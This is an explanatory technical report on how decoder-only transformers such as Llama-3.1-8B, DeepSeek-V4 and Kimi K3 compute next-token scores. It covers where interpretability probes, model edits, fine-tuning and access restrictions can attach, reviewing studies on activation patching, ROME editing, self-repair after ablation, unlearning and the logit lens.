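# Where interpretability, fine-tuning and access controls can attach within transformer language models

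## How a decoder-only transformer turns text into next-token scores

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Most are decoder-only, which means the computation at each position in the text uses only that position and the ones before it.

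Interpretability researchers want to find out what a decoder-only transformer represents. Developers fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behavior, and companies want to control who can use which of its abilities. Each group has to attach its method to some part of the network, such as a matrix of trained numbers or a vector partway through the computation, and a part that suits one job may suit another poorly. This section therefore describes the parts first.

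The worked example is Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024 with weights that anyone can download. Much better open models now exist, but its design is simple, its dimensions are public, and most newer designs are easiest to describe as changes to it.

### From text to vectors

The prompt "A report about the Impressionists" can be followed by "has" but not "have", because the verb must agree with "report" (example adapted from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*). The nearest noun, "Impressionists", is plural, so a model that gets this right must bring information forward from several words back.

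A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For example, it might split "A report about the Impressionists" into six tokens, "A", " report", " about", " the", " Impression" and "ists". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a list of 128,000 tokens, with 100,000 taken from OpenAI's tiktoken tokenizer and 28,000 added for languages other than English. Each token covers an average of 3.94 characters of English, up from 3.17 in Llama 2. The released model adds 256 entries for control markers, such as the one that opens a user's turn, for a total of 128,256.

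Each token is now an integer, which the model uses to look up a row in the embedding matrix. The row for " report" holds 4,096 numbers, the same ones in every prompt. Older models add a second vector at this point to mark the token's position. Llama instead encodes position later, inside attention. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes encoding position inside attention as the usual practice in modern models.

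From here to the end, the model keeps one vector of 4,096 numbers at each of the six positions. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and its length the hidden size.

### What one layer does

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), and each block adds its output to the residual stream $h$:

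$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

The norm step rescales a copy of the vector and leaves the stream itself alone. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{k} h_k^2 + \epsilon}}$$

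The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Doubling every entry of $h$ barely changes the block's input, so the block responds almost entirely to the direction of the stream rather than its length. The gains matter less than they seem to, because one can multiply them into the matrix that follows, as Ferrando and colleagues do to simplify their analysis.

**Attention** is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It consists of 32 heads working in parallel. In each head, three matrices turn the normalised vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, with 128 entries each. The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$, and a softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one:

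$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{128})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{128})}$$

The head's output is the weighted sum of values, $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$. A fourth matrix maps the outputs of all 32 heads back to 4,096 entries, and the block adds the result to the stream.

In the example, a head at the last position could put most of its attention weight on " report" and copy whatever part of that token's value marks a singular noun. Whether Llama has such a head would have to be tested. Ferrando and colleagues split each head into the query and key matrices, which together determine where it copies from, and the value and output matrices, which determine what it copies.

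The limit $j \le i$ is the causal mask. Code implements it by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax, which is the form *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) gives. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, later positions get a weight of exactly zero. The vector at " report" therefore contains no information about Impressionists at any layer.

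The model encodes position by rotating the queries and keys, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE). It splits the 128 entries of each query and key into 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Position then affects the dot product of a query and a key only through the distance between the two tokens. Meta slowed the rotations to support longer texts by raising a constant, the RoPE base, to 500,000. RoPE also prevents analysts from combining a head's query and key matrices into one fixed matrix, because the rotation between them changes with distance.

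Llama-3.1-8B also uses grouped-query attention. It has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, with four query heads sharing each one. Changing one key-value head's key or value matrix therefore affects four query heads at once.

**The MLP** works on each position separately. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) writes out the gated version that Llama-style models use:

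$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x\right)$$

Two matrices each expand the 4,096-entry vector to 14,336 entries. The model applies SiLU, the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, to the first expanded vector, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. It then multiplies the two expanded vectors entry by entry, so that the first gates the second, and a third matrix reduces the product to 4,096 entries.

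Each entry of the wide product is a neuron. When neuron $u$ has the value $n_u$, it adds $n_u$ times column $u$ of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ to the stream, and the block's output is the sum of these 14,336 contributions. Ferrando and colleagues describe a well-known interpretation of the block as a memory, in which a neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern and its outgoing weights store what to add to the stream when that pattern appears. They are describing the older MLP without a gate, where each neuron has one incoming direction. A neuron in Llama has two, so the memory interpretation fits it a little less neatly.

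### From the last layer to a word

After layer 32, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The result is 128,256 raw scores, or logits. PyTorch's *llama3*, the documentation for a function that builds the model, lists the same sequence of token embeddings, layers, a final RMSNorm and a projection into token space. Only the scores at the last position are used to choose the next token, so in the example the vector at "ists" must by now produce a higher score for " has" than for " have".

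Softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{s} \exp(z_s/T)}$$

The user or provider sets the temperature $T$. Near zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At 1, it draws from the model's own distribution. The software can also draw only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen limit, called top-p. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives recommended values of 1.0 for both settings for the DeepSeek-V4 models, which leaves the distribution unchanged. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

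Because every block adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the embedding, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and the outputs of 32 MLPs. Ferrando and colleagues use this to give every component a direct contribution to each logit. The network as a whole is still nonlinear, and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note, argues against speaking of "the linearity of the residual stream". If someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 10, all the later blocks get a different input and, through their norms and MLPs, produce different outputs, so the final vector does not simply shift by $v$. Only the last step, from the normalised final vector to the logits, is linear. The linearity of that step lets outsiders estimate the hidden size of a proprietary model from its outputs.

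I would take the objection seriously here, because it limits what follows from architecture alone.

The note argues that methods that read or edit the residual stream at intermediate layers should be trusted only if their results support them, because the additive form of the equations does not show that such methods work.

### The stored keys and values

The model runs again for each new token, but it doesn't need to recompute the earlier positions. The causal mask prevents each position from depending on later ones, so the keys and values for "A report about the Impressionists" stay the same after the model has produced " has". The software keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache, and computes only the new position.

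The cache is large. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) gives its size in bytes as

$$M = 2 \, L \, H_{kv} \, d_h \, b \, T$$

for $L$ layers, $H_{kv}$ key-value heads, $d_h$ entries per head, $b$ bytes per number and $T$ tokens (here a count, not the temperature). The paper arrives at 128 KiB per token for Mistral 7B, and Llama-3.1-8B has the same values in every place: 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes. At its full window of 131,072 tokens the cache takes 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's own weights at the same precision. With a separate key-value head for every query head it would take four times as much. Most of the recent redesigns of attention start from this number.

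Editing the residual stream at one position while the model runs changes the keys and values that later layers compute there, and these stay in the cache for the rest of the text.

### Llama-3.1-8B in numbers

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists the main dimensions. A copy of the configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, gives the exact vocabulary size and shows that the embedding and unembedding are separate matrices. Many small models use a single matrix for both, so a change to either one also changes the other.

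| Part | Shape | Weights in one copy | Copies | Weights in all | What it produces at each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525.3 million | 1 | 525.3 million | First residual stream vector, 4,096 |
| Attention: query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 32 | 536.9 million | 32 queries of 128 |
| Attention: key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 32 | 134.2 million | 8 keys of 128, cached |
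| Attention: value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 32 | 134.2 million | 8 values of 128, cached |
| Attention: output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 32 | 536.9 million | Vector of 4,096, added to the stream |
| **Attention, whole block** | | **41.9 million** | **32** | **1.34 billion** | |
| MLP: gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 32 | 1.88 billion | Gate values, 14,336 |
| MLP: up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 32 | 1.88 billion | 14,336 neurons, after the gate |
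| MLP: down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 32 | 1.88 billion | Vector of 4,096, added to the stream |
| **MLP, whole block** | | **176.2 million** | **32** | **5.64 billion** | |
| Norm gains | 4,096 | 4,096 | 65 | 0.3 million | Rescaled copy of the stream |
| Unembedding | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525.3 million | 1 | 525.3 million | 128,256 logits |
| **Total** | | | | **8.03 billion** | |

The sum matches the 8.03 billion parameters NVIDIA lists for the model. About 70% of the weights are in the MLPs, 17% in attention and 13% in the two token matrices.

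### Weights, activations and interfaces

The shapes and counts in the table describe weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt. The last column describes activations, which the model computes anew for each text. Changing the weights affects everyone who later uses that copy of the model, while changing an activation affects only one run.

The line between them is not perfectly sharp. For instance, adding the same vector to an MLP's output on every run has the same effect as giving that MLP a bias term, which Llama's MLPs lack.

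The interface is the set of inputs and outputs that a model's owner makes available to other people, such as a prompt, a temperature setting, the generated text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. A user of a hosted model can use only this interface. Someone who downloads Llama has the weights and can compute every activation without going through an interface controlled by Meta.

### How current open-weight models differ

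The open-weight models of 2026 still begin with an embedding lookup and end with logits, but their designers have changed nearly everything the table lists in between.

In a **mixture-of-experts** model, many smaller MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 24 April under the MIT licence. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of its 896 experts, according to Kimi (2026).

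A mixture-of-experts layer does not compute most of its neurons for a given token, so a tool that reads one neuron gets no value when the router doesn't select that neuron's expert. The router is a new place to read or change the model. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, however, a fixed hash of the token ID selects the experts, so the choice carries no information about context (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

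**Compressed keys and values.** DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one short vector per token and derives the keys and values of all heads from it. Based on the dimensions in *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of inference speed, DeepSeek-V3 stores 512 numbers plus 64 for position per token in each layer, for 128 heads, while the Llama 3 models store 2,048. Software can compute a particular head's key or value on demand, but the stored vector is shared by all the heads.

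DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the cache along the text. Some layers merge the entries of every 4 tokens into one, then select only the most relevant merged entries for each query. Others merge the entries of every 128 tokens and use all the merged entries. According to Hugging Face, the first two of the Pro model's 61 layers use the heavier compression, and the rest alternate between the two methods. A short window of recent tokens stays uncompressed. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size needed for Llama's arrangement of 8 ordinary key-value heads of dimension 128.

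Attention weights are harder to interpret in DeepSeek-V4 than in Llama, where each weight links one token to one earlier token. In DeepSeek-V4, a weight on anything but recent text links a token to a blend of several earlier tokens, and the same stored vector serves as both key and value. The weights over the text also need not sum to one, because each head has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator that can account for most of the total.

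**Hybrid attention.** Many models now use ordinary attention in only a minority of layers. The others use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a state of fixed size, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes. In the simplest version the state is a matrix $S$. Each token adds the product of its key and value to it, and a query reads from it:

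$$S \leftarrow S + k\,v^{\top}, \qquad \text{output} = S^{\top} q$$

Kimi Delta Attention, the variant in Kimi K3, adds a decay so that old content fades. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 of these layers and 24 MLA layers in Kimi K3's released configuration. It finds that ordinary attention layers typically make up about a quarter of the total in 2026 hybrids, though it covers only seven. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with the same three-to-one ratio and puts its memory and computation at about a quarter of what an all-softmax design needs. The ratio has some experimental support. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) cites Moonshot's earlier finding that three to one was best at equal computation, with one to one close behind.

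The linear layers don't store a separate key and value for each token, or a table of attention weights to inspect. One token's influence can't be removed by deleting its entry, because every earlier token has gone into the same matrix. For a related reason, the model is harder to serve, and Kimi mentions that the design needed new software to reuse the cache of a shared prompt prefix.

Kimi K3 also omits rotary positions. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it the first frontier-level model he knows of without position embeddings in any layer. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* attributes the model's ability to track word order to the decay in the linear layers. K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, changed the 24 remaining layers to select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query.

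**Altered residual connections.** This change probably matters most for the methods in later sections, because many of them act on the residual stream. Llama adds each block's output to the stream with a weight of one. The stream tends to grow in magnitude with depth, so each block's share of it shrinks. Two current designs address this differently.

DeepSeek-V4 widens the stream. Instead of one vector of $d$ entries per position it keeps $n$ of them, as the rows of a matrix $X$, and updates them by

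$$X \leftarrow B X + C\,F(A X)$$

where $F$ is an attention or MLP block. $A$ mixes the $n$ rows into the one vector that the block receives, $C$ spreads the output back over the rows, and $B$ mixes the rows with each other. All three depend partly on the input. The entries of $B$ are non-negative and its rows and columns each sum to one, which keeps the signal from blowing up over many layers. "The residual stream at layer 20" is now ambiguous: it could mean all $n$ rows, or the mixture $AX$ that the next block gets.

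Kimi K3 and the Yandex model use Attention Residuals, which drop the running sum. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) sets the two rules side by side. The input to block $\ell$ becomes a weighted average of the embedding $v_0$ and the outputs $v_1, \dots, v_{\ell-1}$ of all earlier blocks:

$$h_\ell = \sum_{r=0}^{\ell-1} \pi_{\ell r}\, v_r, \qquad \pi_{\ell r} \propto \exp\left(w_\ell \cdot \mathrm{norm}(v_r)\right)$$

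Each block has its own learned weight vector $w_\ell$. The full version keeps every earlier output in memory. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a version that uses less memory by summing the outputs within groups of layers and averaging over the groups. Raschka reports a small but consistent gain in quality, with about 4% overhead in training and 2% in inference.

In Llama, a vector added to the residual stream at layer 10 is still one term of the sum at layer 30. With Attention Residuals, a vector added to one block's input reaches later blocks only through its effect on that block's output, and each later block gives that output its own weight.

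## What makes a place in the network usable for reading, training or restricting

Llama-3.1-8B has many places to attach something, including its 458,752 neurons and the residual stream before and after every block. People do four different things at these places.

### Four operations

*Reading* means copying an activation out of a run. The run carries on as before and the output doesn't change.

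*Writing* means replacing an activation $a$ with another value $\tilde{a}$ during a run, so that everything downstream computes from $\tilde{a}$.

*Training* changes the weights, usually in small steps of size $\eta$ that reduce a loss $L$ on some set of examples:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L$$

Zhang and colleagues describe a targeted version, in which the developer updates only a chosen subset $w$ and freezes the rest.

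*Gating* means deciding whether a part of the system runs, or whether its output reaches the user. It is unrelated to the gate matrix inside an MLP.

A system prompt, the text a developer puts before the user's message, changes nearly every activation that comes after it, but this does not count as writing to them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a causal model in which the prompt is an outside condition and the activations follow from it. Writing overrides whatever normally determines an activation, whereas a system prompt only changes the outside condition. It is ordinary input, and a user's text in the same context can compete with it.

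An adapter is a small set of added weights. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen matrix $W$. In the smallest version the product is $b\,a^{\top}$, and the changed matrix acts on an input $o$ as

$$(W + b\,a^{\top})\,o = W o + (a \cdot o)\,b$$

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) uses the identity $(W + b\,a^{\top})x = Wx + (a^{\top}x)\,b$ to move between the two views. The left side is a change of weights, while the right side looks like writing, because it adds a vector $b$ to the layer's output at a strength that depends on the input $x$. As long as the adapter stays in its own file, a provider can also gate it by switching it on for some requests and off for others. Merging computes $W + b\,a^{\top}$ once and stores only the sum. The outputs are the same as with the adapter on, but the provider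 can no longer switch it off for individual requests, so a merged adapter counts only as training.

A filter on finished text is a form of gating, although it touches no part of the network. It acts after the model has computed the whole answer, so it works only if the provider controls the software between the model and the user. A provider may also ship software that refuses to load a removable module without permission. But if the user already holds the module's weights, they can load it with other software, so the provider has no gate.

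### From structure to useful places

One operation can serve several purposes. Zhang and colleagues point out that switching off a component to find out what it does is the same operation as switching it off to suppress a behavior. What has to be true of the place differs, though. The argument that knowing the architecture tells you where to attach things has five premises:

1. *Named quantities:* the computation passes through quantities one can point to, such as the residual stream at layer 10.
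2. *Information:* some of them carry the information one wants.
3. *Use:* the model uses that information to produce its output.
4. *Selective effect:* changing it there changes the behavior in question and little else.
5. *No other route:* with that place blocked, nothing else supplies the same capability.

The architecture guarantees only the named quantities, and everything else on the list has to be established by experiment. McGrath and colleagues describe this as an odd position for a science of causes, because researchers know the complete causal graph, can read every value at once and can intervene as often as they like, but almost none of the quantities come with a meaning.

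Reading only requires that the information be present at that place in the network. In "A report about the Impressionists", the vector at the last token very likely carries the fact that "Impressionists" is plural, and a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) could probably detect it. That is enough for someone who wants to know whether a prompt mentions several painters. Explaining behavior also requires that the model use the information, so the probe's result would mislead someone who wants to explain why the model continued with " has", which depends on "report".

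Training requires a place where a change affects the target behavior and little else, which a developer can measure directly by making the change and testing the model. Restricting a capability requires that the model have no other route to it. One good example can show that a place carries information or that the model uses it, but it can't rule out other routes, and a user who wants the capability has a reason to look for them.

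### Activation patching

The standard test for use is activation patching, which swaps an activation between two runs. For the agreement example, a researcher could proceed like this:

1. Run "The reports about the Impressionists" and save the activations.
2. Run "The report about the Impressionists" and record the logit of " has" minus the logit of " have".
3. Run the singular prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the residual stream at " report" after layer 10, with the saved one from " reports". Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
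4. Record the same difference again.

With $F$ for the measured output and $o$ for the chosen activation, Zhang and colleagues write the effect as

$$\Delta F(o) = F(\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

If the model now prefers " have", that vector carried the noun's number and later layers used it. If the model's preference doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because a second copy of the information elsewhere could have preserved the original answer.

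Researchers also patch in zeros, an average over many prompts, or an activation from unrelated text. They often treat these as equivalent ways to remove a component, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that they aren't. Take one number inside the network, such as a neuron's value, with $m$ its average over the two prompts and $\Delta$ its value on the second prompt minus its value on the first. Any replacement value $v$ then has a dose

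$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The unmodified run has $\lambda = 1$, a full swap has $\lambda = -1$, and at $\lambda = 0$ the neuron has the same activation on both prompts. Setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = 2m/\Delta$, which can take almost any value and varies between prompt pairs, so two studies that both "ablated" a neuron may have changed it in quite different ways.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

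Patching became widely known through a study of factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeps facts such as the city the Space Needle is in. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs. The clean run gets "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The corrupted run gets the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually ruins the answer. The third run has the same noise but restores one activation $h$ to its clean value. The indirect effect of $h$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ that comes back:

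$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, clean } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the whole name.

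They then tested this by editing. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the last matrix of an MLP as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. It computes a key $k_*$ for the subject, searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

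where $C$ records how keys vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying out gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, and the form of the update keeps the disturbance to other keys as small as possible. On one benchmark the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. It looked as if tracing had found the right place to edit.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at nine layers. Edits did not work better at layers where the fact had a large traced effect, although they should if tracing finds where a fact is. The correlation between traced effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the traced effect raised this to 94.8%.

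ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain, and a good part of the 94.7% probably comes from that one layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

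Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the same stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured something similar, that any of the middle MLPs could hold any given fact. Tracing may therefore correctly identify where a fact passes through the network and still be useless for choosing where to edit it.

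Both studies used short English prompts and models that are very small by today's standards. Newer results mostly agree with Hase and colleagues. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt phrased it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, traced effect and edit success were strongly correlated in one model (0.98) and much less so in another (0.33). By contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better and more specific edits at layers with larger traced effects. For a version of Gemma 3 that also handles images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits succeeded 95.2% of the time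 at traced layers and 94.8% at the last three layers. The gap was larger, 75.0 against 70.9, on a finer-grained test of generalization. A developer who needs the best layer in a particular model should test several.

Wang and Veitch also challenged the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behavior such as truthfulness is located. They used a known recipe for making Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, more truthful. Probes pick out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and the researcher adds a fixed vector at each. The chosen heads did far better than random ones with this recipe, but the advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Sixteen random heads then often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer. Of 24 single heads picked at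 random, five worked well enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. This single-head result is slightly weaker than it sounds because the edit is not fully local. It writes through one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer.

The weight matrices that matter for a task can change during fine-tuning, which makes it hard to choose in advance which ones to train. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which matrices mattered for a task while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on it. The important set kept changing, much more in attention than in the MLPs. They then compared training only the 800 matrices that mattered at the start with training 800 random ones. Both beat training everything, but the selected matrices had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Selection did somewhat better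 when the aim was to make the model forget hazardous biology, a task that depends mostly on MLPs, with a forgetting score of 0.736 against 0.716 and slightly less damage to other knowledge. Chen and colleagues take this as the reason earlier work found selection so helpful, though a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence. Selecting the matrices that mattered after a trial run of fine-tuning worked much better, but this requires fine-tuning the model first.

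Some researchers blame the tracing method rather than the idea of localization. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that methods which score components by their effect on the output tend to pick the ones that extract a fact late in the computation. Editing the earlier MLPs that look the fact up gave more robust results. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) still uses patching, on 128 matched pairs of prompts, to narrow the search from layers to blocks to single matrices. It then ranks the weights within a matrix by a gradient score, but limits its causal claim to the matrices, which seems about as much as patching can support.

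Whether a change affects only its target also depends on the model as a whole. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three unlearning algorithms tested, models that represented different knowledge more separately lost less of what they were supposed to keep, so a badly entangled model may have no good place to edit.

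### Later layers compensate for removed ones

Removing a layer to test its importance can understate its direct contribution to a model's output. McGrath and colleagues measured two effects for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the top token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when one removes the layer and lets all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because later layers also lose an input they may need.

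Removing an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect with single heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The amount made up varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final norm, which doesn't respond specifically to the missing head. Removing a vector that points the same way as the stream shortens the stream, so the norm divides by a smaller number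 and enlarges everything that remains.

Removing part of a network can understate its importance if other parts compensate. In a well-studied case, GPT-2 small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

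Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component under any method that scores components one at a time in the intact model. They instead remove the main heads first, then rank the others by how much each one's importance increases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at finding the known backups, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

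Ahmad and colleagues doubt that real backups are dormant. They asked four models whether simple statements were true. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron in layer 18 accounted for 53% of the preference for the right verdict. They varied the dose $\lambda$ of the main neurons and measured what each later component $r$ contributed. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

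A component that activates only when the main neuron fails would show a flat line and then a bend. Most of the 68 components had a negative $\gamma_r$, which means they counteract the main neuron all the time, and removing it only stops it from holding them back. Seven of the ten testable heads in the GPT-2 circuit behaved the same way. The final norm explained at most 4.5% of the effect here, far less than Rushing and Nanda found. The evidence comes from one narrow task with a one-word answer, so it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

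The network can also compensate when heads are damaged but not removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) stored each weight of certain heads in Pythia-410M in only 4 bits, with deliberately poor settings, and the rest of the network still compensated for part of the damage.

When the goal is explanation, a small effect from removing a component is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter. The problem is worse for restriction, because a company that removes the attention heads most responsible for a capability may find that most of the capability remains, even before any user tries to recover it.

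Users can also try to recover forgotten information by training the model further. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LACUNA*, using models in which they knew where the information was. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, and let the details of each group of people change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three current methods for making a model forget.

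In the smaller model, the most effective method suppressed email addresses well, but it changed the weights that held them hardly any differently from the others, scoring 0.515 where 0.5 is chance. A simple method for which Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights to change scored 0.915. They then fine-tuned each model on other people's details and asked for the suppressed addresses up to 200 times per person. The model edited at the specified weights revealed the fewest addresses, while models edited with two of the other methods revealed a large share.

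This is the best evidence so far that targeting the right weights makes the removal of a memory last, although for phone numbers and driver's licenses, removal by the most effective ordinary method lasted equally well. The evidence also comes from models built to store memories in a small set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not do this, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights or modules during training.

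## Reading the residual stream with lenses and probes

Researchers read the residual stream more often than any other part of a transformer, because every block reads from it and adds its output to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream vectors at all positions after layer 10 determine everything that layers 11 to 32 compute. Any result from the first 10 layers that later layers use must therefore be in those vectors. (Kimi K3 is an exception, because its blocks also read directly from the outputs of earlier blocks.) Llama's stream vectors also have 4,096 entries at every depth, so a researcher can use the same tool after the embedding and after each of the 64 blocks (two per layer).

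A single entry in the residual stream usually means nothing on its own. Each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix. Reading the stream therefore requires finding the right directions first. Lenses get them from the model's output vocabulary, while probes learn them from labelled examples.

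### The logit lens

Write $h_\ell$ for the stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and $h_L$ for the stream after the last layer. The model computes its logits from $h_L$, which is $h_\ell$ plus the outputs $o_b$ of all the blocks in between:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{b \text{ after } \ell} o_b$$

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out the sum:

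$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The lens needs no training and gives the prediction the model would make if every later block added nothing, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains. For "A report about the Impressionists", one could apply the lens at "ists" after each layer and look for the layer where " has" overtakes " have".

The logit lens relies on the assumption that a concept has the same direction at layer $\ell$ as at the output. This is reasonable near the end, where few blocks remain. It fails in early layers because later blocks change these directions, and the top words there are often fragments unrelated to the text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that the logit lens doesn't work at all for some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

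The tuned lens, from 2023, adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

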